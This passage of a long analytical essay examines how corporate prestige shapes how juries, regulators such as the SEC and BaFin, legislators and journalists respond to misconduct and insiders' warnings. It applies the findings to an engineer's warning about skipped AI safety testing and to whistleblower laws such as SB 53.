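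Settlements could also affect how often admired companies win at trial. A corporate defence lawyer told McDonnell and King that companies settle when the evidence against them is clear, so that "it is only the hard cases that go to trial". If admired companies try harder to settle the strongest claims against them, they will win more of the trials that remain, even before a neutral jury. McDonnell and King checked for this and found that high-status companies in their data were no more likely to settle than others.

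But McDonnell and King's data probably omit most settlements. Contexts' *When Discrimination Goes to Court* reports that about 60% of discrimination cases filed in federal court end in a settlement, typically with a confidentiality agreement, and that only 6% go to trial. Settlements made up just 17% of the cases McDonnell and King found.

The halo effect could produce what looks like a halo tax, even if no juror feels betrayed. If jurors demand stronger evidence before they find against a company they admire, the admired companies that lose will be the ones with the worst conduct, and they will deserve larger penalties on average. The test for biased officials rests on the same reasoning.

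McDonnell and King tried to correct for this kind of selection statistically. Their method relies partly on how often juries in the same state found companies liable for the same type of discrimination in the previous year. Companies in the data lost less often where others had recently lost, the opposite of what one would expect, which makes the correction harder to trust.

Jurors are also imperfect stand-ins for the people who receive safety warnings. They hear both sides at length and will probably never deal with the company again. They judge a familiar kind of wrongdoing, whereas specialists disagree on the technical question of whether an AI model has been tested adequately. The status scores came from executives and analysts, not from the jurors. All the companies were large and fairly visible, so the study compares well-known firms with even more admired ones and is weak evidence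 about how people would treat the same complaint against an unknown company.

### When the misconduct is on record

Researchers studying a scandal in the British Parliament could largely avoid the problem of not knowing who was guilty. Members of Parliament (MPs) could claim money for a second home, and the details of their claims were confidential until they unexpectedly became public in May 2009. An official review led by Thomas Legg later calculated how much each MP should repay. In *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status*, Graffin, Bundy and colleagues (2013) could therefore compare 644 MPs using a measure of improper claims that did not depend on whom reporters had chosen to investigate. James Wade, one of the researchers, told Emory Business that the scandal was a natural experiment.

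The main measure of status was whether an MP had an honour, either a title before the name, such as "Sir", or letters after it. Honoured MPs had not made significantly larger improper claims than other MPs, but newspapers wrote more about their part in the scandal. Coverage was 71% greater for MPs with titles and 31% greater for those with letters, after adjusting for the size of their total claims and their coverage before the scandal.

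Honours also affected which MPs left Parliament by the next election, in 2010. MPs with honours were more likely than similar MPs without them to keep their seats if their repayments were small, but less likely if their repayments were large. At the 90th percentile of repayments, the predicted chance of leaving was 23% for MPs without honours, 29% for those with letters after their names and 36% for those with titles. At the 99th percentile, MPs with titles were nearly three times as likely to leave as MPs without honours. The size of the repayment made little difference for MPs without honours.

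This partly supports McDonnell and King's two-stage account, since the same honour helped some MPs and hurt others. In that account, prestige becomes a liability when doubt about fault disappears. Here, however, the public learned about small and large claims at the same time, and the seriousness of the offence mattered more than whether it was certain. An AI developer might therefore keep the benefit of its prestige after admitting a minor safety lapse, and lose it only over something the public considers grave.

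The evidence for the reversal comes from few people. Only 42 MPs had honours, and just 14 of them had repayments large enough to put them at a disadvantage. The researchers got similar results when they compared honoured MPs with others who had been about as likely to receive an honour. Frontbench MPs, who have status as leading figures in their parties, received 41% more scandal coverage, but voters and parties were not significantly more sensitive to the size of their repayments.

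### Knowing that something went wrong, but not who did it

Even when a failure is proven, it may be unclear who was responsible. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, using 276 retracted papers written by teams. The sample excluded papers whose authors had reported the error themselves and authors with more than one retraction. Readers of one of these papers know that it was seriously flawed but usually can't tell which author was to blame.

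The researchers measured blame by counting citations to papers that the authors had published before the retraction. They compared each paper with others from the same field and year that had been cited about as often until then. The average author lost about 11% of yearly citations to earlier work. Authors in the top tenth for eminence lost little or nothing. Less eminent authors lost the most when they had an eminent co-author, and much less when their co-authors were newcomers with no earlier publications.

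Jin and colleagues show that readers following Bayes' rule could produce this pattern. Suppose that careful scientists make a serious error in 5% of their papers and careless ones in 20%, and that one such error makes a paper false. Before the retraction, readers are 95% confident that a famous author is careful and 50% confident that a junior co-author is.

| Author | Co-author | Belief that the author is careful, before | After the retraction |
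|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Junior | 95% | 91% |
| Junior | Famous | 50% | 30% |
| Junior | Another junior | 50% | 36% |

A junior author whose paper is retracted fares worse with a famous co-author than with an equally unknown one, because readers find it hard to believe that the famous author made the mistake. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) found that scientists often stop publishing altogether after a retraction, particularly if they are less experienced.

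Something similar could happen at an AI company. If a model causes harm, outsiders may learn that the safety tests failed without learning whether the chief executive ignored a warning or the engineer ran the tests badly. The company's prestige could still protect its leaders when nobody disputes the failure, at the expense of the engineer who warned them. Outsiders would know whom to blame if they saw a dated memo showing that the engineer objected.

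Prestige stops protecting scientists when the culprit is obvious. Jin and colleagues looked separately at scientists who were the only common author on several retracted papers. These scientists lost many citations, and their previous standing made no detectable difference. Azoulay, who also studied the Howard Hughes appointments, compared the lead scientists on different retracted papers in a 2017 study with Bonatti and Krieger. Eminent scientists suffered especially large penalties for fraud or misconduct, a halo tax that Jin and colleagues did not find. Honest mistakes brought no significant penalty to anyone.

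Lu and colleagues found that authors who reported their own mistakes lost no citations, so Jin and colleagues excluded self-reported errors from their later study. A developer that discloses a skipped test before the engineer does might also avoid much of the damage to its reputation, though a regulator may be less forgiving of a danger to the public than scientists are of errors.

Prestige can also lower people's opinion when nobody has done anything wrong. McDonnell and King cite a 2014 study by Kovács and Sharkey, who found that readers rated books more negatively after the books had won prestigious awards. The awards may have raised expectations, or they may have attracted readers whose tastes the books didn't suit. In either case, the finding concerns disappointment with a product rather than blame. Its closest parallel in AI is a user who expects too much of a celebrated company's new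 model, and it offers little evidence about whether that user would believe an employee's accusation.

### What celebrity does to an executive

Fame may also change how leaders behave before anyone accuses them. Graffin and colleagues studied chief executives who had won "CEO of the Year" awards from major business magazines between 1999 and 2004, and a random sample who had won none. They counted how many later fell from grace, meaning the board forced them out, prosecutors indicted them within two years of their leaving, or they led the company into bankruptcy.

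| Awards won | Chief executives | Fell from grace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| One or two | 674 | 48 | 7% |
| Three or four | 91 | 13 | 14% |
| Five or more | 28 | 8 | 29% |

One or two awards made no difference, and the highest rate comes from only 28 people. The comparison does not adjust for company size or the executive's tenure, either of which could affect both the number of awards and the chance of a fall. It also cannot distinguish worse behaviour from closer scrutiny, since a board may dismiss a star executive for conduct it would tolerate in someone less visible. Graffin and colleagues designed their study of MPs to separate these two explanations, and they found evidence for closer scrutiny but none for worse behaviour.

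Other researchers think celebrity does change executives. Hayward, Rindova and Pollock argued in 2004 that some chief executives come to believe their own flattering coverage and grow overconfident in their judgement. Graffin and colleagues group this argument with research linking high status to a sense of invulnerability and entitlement.

Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied what happens after executives win awards. McDonnell and King cite their work for the finding that companies led by prestigious executives often underperform, which they attribute partly to investors' raised expectations. Graffin and colleagues cite it as linking star status to the manipulation of earnings statements. The two findings are consistent, since an executive who can no longer meet expectations has a reason to make the results look better than they are.

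In 2018, Lovelace and three co-authors proposed a different mechanism, in which coverage casts a celebrity executive in a role, such as the rebel or the saviour of a failing company, and the executive then finds it hard to act out of character. A leader could become rigid this way without being overconfident.

Of these effects, overconfidence seems the most likely to make a leader dismiss an internal warning. An executive who credits past success to superior judgement can easily dismiss an engineer's warning that the next launch is dangerous, especially if earlier launches went well despite similar fears. Rigidity would matter when acting on the warning means abandoning the role that made the executive famous. A chief executive celebrated for speed would find it harder to delay a model than one celebrated for caution, who might even welcome the warning.

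The pressure that leads executives to manipulate earnings could also affect how they treat safety warnings. An executive who feels compelled to report good news may not want to hear about a failed test, or may want to keep it out of the company's safety report. Pay could add to this pressure. Wade and colleagues (2006) found that star chief executives earned more than others when their companies did well and less when their companies did badly, so a costly delay might reduce a star's pay more.

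The halo tax, however, gives a famous executive a good reason to listen to the engineer's warning. The warning is a chance to fix the problem before it becomes a scandal, for which a famous company can expect more coverage and harsher punishment than a less famous one. McDonnell and King suggest that heavier penalties may deter prestigious companies from misconduct. That depends on executives expecting someone to prove the fault, and overconfident executives may not expect this.

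These studies of executives measure pay, profits, accounting and dismissals, which show how an executive's career or company turned out, but not whether an employee had raised a concern beforehand or how the executive responded. A direct test would need records of internal warnings from before and after an executive became famous, and a comparison group of executives whose fame did not change. Even then, a fall in the number of warnings could mean either that employees had fewer concerns or that they had become more reluctant to raise them with a celebrity.

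The person at the top may also matter less than the organisation. In *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations*, Dougal, Griffin and Hutton (2026) examined federal lawsuits against more than 11,000 companies from 1992 to 2018. A small set of companies accounted for a large share of the lawsuits, and lasting differences between companies explained much more of the variation than industry or location did. Hiring a chief executive from outside was not associated with a decline in litigation. The pattern suggests that a company's habits can survive a change of leader, although the study did not examine celebrity executives separately and a lawsuit is not proof of discrimination.

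Juries seem to make little use of such a record. According to Kellogg Insight, companies with previous discrimination suits paid lower punitive damages than companies without them. McDonnell suggested that jurors see a repeat offender as a collection of individuals rather than as one organisation with a bad character. If officials think the same way, they may give a second or third warning from inside an AI company less weight than they should, because they will treat each one as a dispute with a different manager.

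## How regulators and legislators respond to warnings about admired firms

Regulators can make the same mistake as juries and treat each complaint about a company as a separate matter. Between 1992 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, received six substantive complaints about the investment manager Bernard Madoff. It opened several inquiries and missed his enormous fraud each time. Madoff was respected on Wall Street, and his prestige may have protected him. Knowing how admiration could sway an official who takes no bribes would help to judge whether it did.

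### Influence without bribes

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Traditional theories assume that officials do this out of material self-interest. They may take bribes, hope for better-paid industry jobs, or give in to legislators whom the companies support. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by contrast, describes cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because of who holds it. They may sincerely believe that they are serving the public. Kwak argues that this happens through identity, status and relationships.

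Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the groups are assigned by chance. Officers randomly assigned to platoons in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau. When an executive introduced himself to an employee of the institution's existing regulator, whom he took for one of the visitors, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

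An official who trained as an AI researcher might feel the same kinship with the staff of a famous laboratory. That kinship would not necessarily help the company in the engineer's case, because the engineer belongs to the same profession.

Status is the route closest to prestige. People tend to adopt the opinions of those they admire, even on subjects where those people have no special knowledge. Kwak cites a society in which great turtle hunters are listened to more than other people, although skill at hunting turtles is no sign of skill in public affairs. The tendency is stronger when people find it hard to learn about a subject themselves.

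Finance had become highly mathematical by the 1990s, and bank regulators had to consider whether banks could use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed as a cushion against losses. The old rules were crude, since they treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan. The new theory had received little practical testing, but famous economists supported it. Kwak accepts that academic endorsement can be a sensible guide to whether a theory is correct. But officials also gained status by subscribing to the latest ideas, which gave them a reason to agree that was unrelated to the evidence.

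Relationships influence people through ordinary sympathy. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a meeting at the US Treasury feeling warmer towards the officials there, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, who went to a similar meeting, the only material benefit was cookies. Large companies have many more chances to create this sympathy than critics such as an engineer who has just resigned, who is unlikely to get even one meeting. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, who chaired the US derivatives regulator, estimated that more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months were with large institutions or corporations.

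These ties are hard to separate from the hope of a later job. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists. An official who does not want to join them still knows them as former colleagues, so a ban on taking industry jobs would remove the financial motive but not the friendship.

Cultural capture does not always favour industry. People who join an environmental agency often have strong views about protecting the environment, and well-organised opponents of the companies they regulate also meet officials regularly. The same could be true of an AI agency whose staff came from safety research.

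The main weakness of the cultural capture theory is that it is very hard to test. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on officials' social lives are scarce. A disastrous outcome does not prove that the decision behind it was unreasonable at the time. An official who sets aside an engineer's complaint can nearly always give a respectable reason, such as a lack of documents. One way around this is to compare how an agency treats many similar requests from companies of different status.

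### Status and drug approvals

Jerry Kim's *Arbiter of science* (2012) examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review 839 new drug applications that it approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with higher scientific status got their approvals faster.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, which covered 884 applications. In that version, Kim measured a company's status by its share of all patent citations received by the sampled drug companies over five years. Drugs from companies in the top 15% spent roughly 200 fewer days in review than those from a company of median status. The published estimate may differ because the sample changed.

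Kim found that a company's status in unrelated fields sped up FDA review more than its status in the field of the drug under review. If faster reviews only meant that the FDA correctly expected better work from better companies, status in the relevant field should have mattered most. In the discrimination cases, a company's general prestige also helped it when jurors decided whether it was liable, while its reputation as an employer made no detectable difference. But a company with strong science across many fields may also employ people who prepare excellent applications in all of them, which could explain the faster reviews without favoritism.

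According to Kim's own summary, the advantage of high-status companies grew after a major product withdrawal by any company in the industry. In the earlier version of the paper, the FDA slowed its approvals after such a withdrawal, but less so for high-status companies. McDonnell and King cite the paper slightly differently, as showing that status eases regulators' concerns after a company has had recent product failures, but the finding doesn't show that regulators forgive an admired company its own failures. It suggests that an accident at one AI company could make officials warier of all the others, especially the obscure ones.

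Speed is also an imperfect measure of how well an agency decides. RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of non-clinical influences on FDA decisions and found that two-thirds used approval speed as a proxy for decision quality. Patients benefit when a good drug is approved quickly, so Kim's result would be worrying only if the drugs approved faster because of status turned out to be worse. All the drugs in Kim's sample were approved, and the study involved no accusations against companies, so the Madoff case is a more direct test of how regulators respond to warnings.

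### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a real brokerage firm alongside an investment business that was a Ponzi scheme. He paid investment clients with other clients' money and invented the profits. He confessed in December 2008. Prosecutors put his investors' losses at between $13 billion and $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had failed to catch him. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and produced a report of more than 450 pages, OIG-509, in August 2009. Kotz summarised it at a hearing the following month, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010). The six complaints were:

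| When the SEC received it | Source | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Not named in the testimony | An unregistered company was offering "100-percent safe" investments to special customers |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst | The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" |
| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | Madoff did not seem to be trading options in the volume he claimed, and his returns bore no relation to the market |
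| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC examiners found at another firm | The firm's staff had worked out step by step that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading |
| October 2005 | An anonymous informant | Madoff's company was secretive and might be running a sophisticated scheme on a massive scale |
| December 2006, with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | A major scandal was possible, and Madoff kept two sets of records |

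The SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations, but did not check Madoff's trades with an independent third party in any of them. One team drafted a letter asking the securities dealers' association for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to read. The reply would have contained very little data, since Madoff was not making the trades. Kotz agreed with the committee's chairman that a single letter or phone call would have exposed the fraud.

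Madoff's stature did affect the people who examined him. Kotz said that Madoff had a very good reputation and that many people could not believe he was running a Ponzi scheme. Madoff sat with junior examiners for hours a day, dropped names, and told them he was on the short list to be the SEC's next chairman. When they caught him in contradictions, they often accepted implausible explanations. In 2006 he told investigators that his returns came from a "gut feel" for the market. Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, concluded from the report that SEC staff had shown Madoff more deference than they showed the people who reported him. The Washington Times (2009) reported that another Republican senator, Charles Grassley, blamed a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite".

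Kotz looked hard for bribery or pressure from above and found neither. He also examined the case of an SEC official who had married into the Madoff family and found no evidence that the relationship had any effect. These findings make traditional capture unlikely, but they don't establish cultural capture, because Kotz also found plenty of ordinary incompetence.

The examination teams of 2004 and 2005 were relatively inexperienced and included brokerage specialists who did not understand investment management. The teams looked for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price change, and nobody began by asking how to investigate a Ponzi scheme. Two offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it until Madoff told one of them. The agency had a database for preventing this, but one office had not entered its examination and the other did not check.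 Managers also wanted a certain number of examinations each year, so supervisors told examiners who wanted to continue that their time was up.

The supervisors' role weakens the case that prestige was the main cause. Madoff mostly charmed the junior staff, but many of them worked long hours and wanted to take the inquiry further, and their supervisors stopped them. The supervisors may have admired Madoff too, but a quota and a narrow definition of the task would have stopped an inquiry into an unknown manager just as effectively.

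Madoff's reputation is an even weaker explanation for the failure of the earliest inquiry. An examiner who worked on it in 1992 said, in testimony published among the SEC's exhibits, that they had never heard of Madoff before and learned nothing about his reputation when they began. The 1992 team still made much the same mistake as the later ones. They concentrated on an associate of Madoff's and never properly checked Madoff's own business, even after they learned that he made all the investment decisions. This is one person's recollection, and colleagues may have known more, but it shows that the mistake could happen without the examiner being swayed by Madoff's reputation.

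Madoff's fame did not affect everyone in the same way. The SEC's Boston office understood Markopolos's complaint and wanted an investigation. It passed the case to New York, where Madoff was based, and its head wrote personally to the head of the New York office to stress the case's importance. Private firms that checked Madoff's returns before investing also concluded that something was wrong, although many suspected a different offence from the one he was committing.

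Prestige was therefore probably a contributing cause rather than the main one. It best explains why investigators accepted bad answers from Madoff after they had caught him lying. It explains much less about the missing expertise, the unsent letters or the failure to share files. A firmer estimate would require comparing this case with how the same offices handled similar complaints against obscure managers, which Kotz's investigation did not do.

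The New York investigators also discounted Markopolos's complaint because he was not an insider and had mentioned a reward. Kotz pointed out that the reward could have applied only to front-running, which Markopolos had described as unlikely. Someone who wanted the money would have pressed that accusation instead of the Ponzi scheme. An engineer warning about their own AI company would be an insider, but regulators could easily still doubt their motives.

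Kotz also objected that nobody at the SEC had considered the complaints together. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an admired manager is a fraud, and that a detailed complaint is ten times as likely if the manager is a fraud as if he is honest. By Bayes' rule, one complaint raises the probability of fraud to about 1%, a second, independent complaint raises it to about 9%, and a third to about 50%. An official who considers each complaint separately will reach 1% each time and close the file. The three versions of Markopolos's complaint would count as roughly one, because they came from the same person, but the hedge fund manager and the staff of the other firm had reached their suspicions independently.

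An official who considers fraud impossible will not change their mind however many complaints arrive, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Kotz likewise argued that the staff could not investigate properly unless they were able to believe the accusation might be true.

The failed inquiries then added to Madoff's prestige. He told hesitant investors that the SEC had just examined him, and some took this as an endorsement. One sophisticated hedge fund professional had read Markopolos's complaint and still felt sure that Madoff was honest, reasoning that the SEC would otherwise have caught him. In Goldman's terms, this investor took the SEC for an independent expert when it had largely relied on Madoff's word. An AI company could benefit in the same way if it told the public that a government institute had tested its model and few people asked what the institute had been able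 to check.

### When a regulator turns on the critics

The SEC neglected warnings, but Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, took action against people who had published them. Wirecard, a payments company, joined the DAX index of Germany's leading listed companies in September 2018. Many Germans saw the company as proof that their country could produce a technology champion. From January 2019, the *Financial Times* used internal documents to report on suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office. Pav Gill, formerly Wirecard's senior lawyer in Asia, later came forward as a source.

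In February 2019 BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned new short positions (bets that a share price will fall) in Wirecard for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation against several people, including two Financial Times journalists. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after it admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists that September.

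In November 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority published a review of how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. It criticised BaFin and the private body that examined company accounts on BaFin's behalf. That body had not properly addressed the allegations from the press and whistleblowers. The reviewers also saw a risk of political influence, because BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. They found that BaFin knew too little about which of its own employees held Wirecard shares.

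These findings fit several explanations. Pride in a national champion is a form of prestige, and it could have made officials more willing to believe in a conspiracy of speculators than in a fraud. But a ministry's interest in a large German company is partly economic, and employees who own shares have a financial motive. BaFin also had some reason to suspect short sellers, who had attacked Wirecard before and stood to gain from bad news. The European authority had endorsed the short-selling ban in 2019, and its later review covered the supervision of accounts without reassessing the ban.

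In the Wirecard case, unlike the Madoff case, the regulator already had a story in which the critics were the wrongdoers. An AI developer could offer officials a similar story about an engineer who has joined a competitor. Prestige does not always protect a firm, though. American regulators moved quickly against Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing company, once an insider had complained.

### Two Senate hearings on AI

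Unlike regulators, legislators rarely have to decide whether a particular complaint is true. They choose whom to invite to testify, what to ask and whether to pass a law. The same US Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from the head of OpenAI in 2023 and from critics of the industry in 2024, which makes the two hearings useful to compare. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee both times, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican.

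Sam Altman testified at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, beside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, a scientist critical of the industry. The evening before, Altman had spoken at a dinner attended by about 60 members of the House of Representatives. At the hearing he called for a new agency to license the most powerful models, and senators received him warmly. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules himself. Senators also raised harder subjects, such as elections, copyright and lost jobs, but they mostly treated Altman as an adviser on regulation rather than the head of a company they might need to investigate.

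On September 17, 2024, the subcommittee heard from four industry insiders. Helen Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had worked on safety research at OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell had co-led an AI ethics team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Saunders made the most specific accusation. He said OpenAI had put deploying quickly ahead of rigour, and that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced models.

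Blumenthal and Hawley treated these witnesses as credible and asked what Congress should do. If prestige affected the two hearings, it did not make the senators dismiss the critics. The clearer difference was in access. Altman had dinner with dozens of legislators before he testified, the kind of contact that Kwak's relationship route describes.

The difference in status did not lead to different legal outcomes either. Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that included licensing, which Altman had supported, but Congress did not enact it. The 2024 hearing also did not lead directly to a binding safety law. Altman's fame may have helped set the agenda, but it did not overcome the usual obstacles to passing a bill.

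The comparison has limits even as an account of tone. Altman was discussing a technology in general, not answering a former employee's accusation. Public attitudes and opinions of OpenAI had also changed in the 16 months between the hearings. A closer test would be a hearing where the company and its accuser testified before the same senators on the same day.

Some AI policy experts think status helps companies influence regulators, although they mention several other forms of influence more often. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry could capture its regulators. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine information management. Seven named cultural capture through status, and seven named influence over the media.

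These numbers reflect which channels experts mentioned in the interviews, and an expert who did not mention status may still think it important. They also do not measure each channel's strength, since an influence that many experts notice may be less effective than one that few notice. Still, the ranking suggests that a company does not need officials' admiration if it can choose the questions they discuss and supply most of the information. Prestige may help with both, because officials are more likely to take a call from a famous laboratory.

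### Reporting channels

A legal reporting channel can make an official's impression of a company less important. The law defines what counts as a reportable danger, so the official has to compare the complaint with a written standard instead of just judging whether the company seems likely to cut corners. Protection from retaliation makes it safer for an employee to hand over documents, such as a dated log showing that a test was skipped. If an agency records every report in one place, it can also notice when several people have made the same accusation.

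California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but do not have to prove it. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

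The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who makes one. Their officers and directors must receive summaries at least quarterly, which makes it harder for a chief executive to claim not to have known about a warning. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the warnings received.

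SB 53 would probably cover the engineer in the opening example, because it protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague from another team who saw the same log might not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A skipped test might meet that threshold if it concerned help with biological weapons, but not if it concerned bad medical advice to individual users.

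The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. Senator Grassley, who blamed deference to the elite for the SEC's failure over Madoff, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide in time, go to court. Companies could not use employment agreements to waive these rights.

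The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act in any official EU language. They can also stay anonymous while exchanging messages with the office, so officials can ask follow-up questions. From August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive also protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

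Anonymity keeps officials from discounting a warning because the engineer who sent it is unknown, but they still see the company's name and may be swayed by its prestige. They also lose information that Goldman would want them to have, such as whether the engineer ran the tests or has a grudge. A reporting channel can reduce this loss by confirming the engineer's role without revealing their identity.

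None of these laws guarantees that anyone will check whether a report is true. The SEC had ways to receive complaints about Madoff, and Markopolos used them repeatedly. It had no rule requiring examiners to confirm a suspect's account with an outside source, a reform Kotz considered one of the most important. For an AI regulator, the equivalent would be to obtain the test records directly, or have an independent team repeat the tests, before accepting the company's explanation.

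## How journalists choose sources and report insiders' warnings

Reporters can't demand a company's test records, as regulators often can, so they have to find someone willing to hand them over. An engineer's warning reaches the public only if a reporter hears about it, confirms it and persuades an editor to print it over the company's objections. Fame can help either the engineer or the company in this process.

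### From warning to story

The engineer may write to a reporter, or a reporter may notice the resignation and call. The employer's fame helps, because a safety engineer leaving a well-known company is news even before anyone knows the reason. But the company has been talking to reporters all along. In the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 study of news sources, a British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. The study also quotes a journalist who admitted that reporters may stick too long with anyone who "has got a plausible manner and speaks well". An engineer who has never given an interview and is worried about a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to come across that way.

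The reporter then looks for documents or a second witness. Careful reporters want corroboration before they accuse any company, so a long delay at this stage is not evidence of deference. Admiration for the company could still make the reporter want more proof, and a full-time AI reporter may worry about losing interviews and early access to products. But a famous laboratory may also be easier to check, because it has more former employees to call.

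Next, the company gets a chance to reply. It can deny the story, offer an interview with its chief executive or threaten to sue. The threat depends more on money than on esteem, so an unpopular company with good lawyers can make it too. Esteem matters more for the denial, because editors may give extra credit to a Nobel laureate who vouches for the tests, as journal reviewers did to Vernon Smith's paper.

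The reporter also has to decide what the story is about. The skipped test could be presented as a danger to the public, a quarrel at work or a scientific disagreement. A celebrated chief executive is an easy main character, so the reporter may focus on a conflict between two people and mention the missing days of testing only near the end.

Other outlets then choose whether to cover the story too. Journalists at tabloids and online outlets told the Reuters Institute that they had traffic targets, which favour stories about names readers know. Some also admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. A warning about a famous company could therefore appear in twenty places within a day and still rest on one interview, so an official can't assume that each article independently confirms it.

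### Who gets quoted

Source counts in AI news give some idea of who has the advantage before any dispute begins. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Most articles were framed around the industry's concerns, and the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics 17%.

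The following year, the Reuters Institute counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI specialists at universities in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with ties to industry had 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as their colleagues, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The number of citations a specialist had did not predict how often the outlets mentioned them.

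Reporters' deference to companies is only one possible explanation for these figures. Technology companies were hiring prominent researchers at the time, so a scholar's fame may have led to the job rather than resulted from it. The count of mentions goes back to 1980 and could include articles from before a scholar joined a company. Companies also have large press offices, and a reporter on a deadline may quote the person a press office offers out of convenience rather than admiration for the company.

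Twelve of the 300 scholars, nine of them with strong industry ties, accounted for 64.1% of all mentions, while more than half of the 300 were never mentioned. The industry's large share of mentions therefore mostly reflects the popularity of a few people. The study counted names, so it cannot show whether an article praised, doubted or accused a scholar's employer.

A more recent study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a more even balance in articles about text-generating AI published in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. Of the 1,247 people quoted on the subject, 30% came from business and 30% from science. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among the most frequently quoted, but each made up less than 3% of the total. The German and British studies covered different countries and counted sources differently, so their figures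 don't establish that the industry's share declined.

The balance shifts when experts are grouped by type of expertise. Among the 730 people whom Lüders and colleagues classed as experts, about 41% knew how to build AI systems, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered ethical judgements, and only 20% offered scientific knowledge of how the technology works. These shares are tentative because the coders did not agree closely enough on the categories. Still, they suggest that a reporter who wants a technical opinion on the engineer's skipped test will often ask someone who works for a developer.

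The study did not count whistleblowers who only reveal inside information as experts, on the grounds that outsiders cannot consult them because they don't know what to ask until the insider tips them off. This distinction is sensible and close to Goldman's between an expert and a witness, but it means the study provides little evidence about how often newspapers quote people like the engineer.

### A more cautious tone

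Coverage of AI used to be favourable. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive reporting. Most of that research predates the surge of interest in generative AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The share of articles with language about danger rose from 38% to 45%. In sentences about AI, words such as "warn" and "warning" became about three times as common relative to other language.

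Articles about AI drew cautionary morals more often in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two AI models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 articles published in these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but the gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers accounted for how negative each article was overall.

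That adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. A comparison with other news is more informative. North American articles about AI had a 33% predicted chance of being negative, compared with 41% for articles on other subjects.

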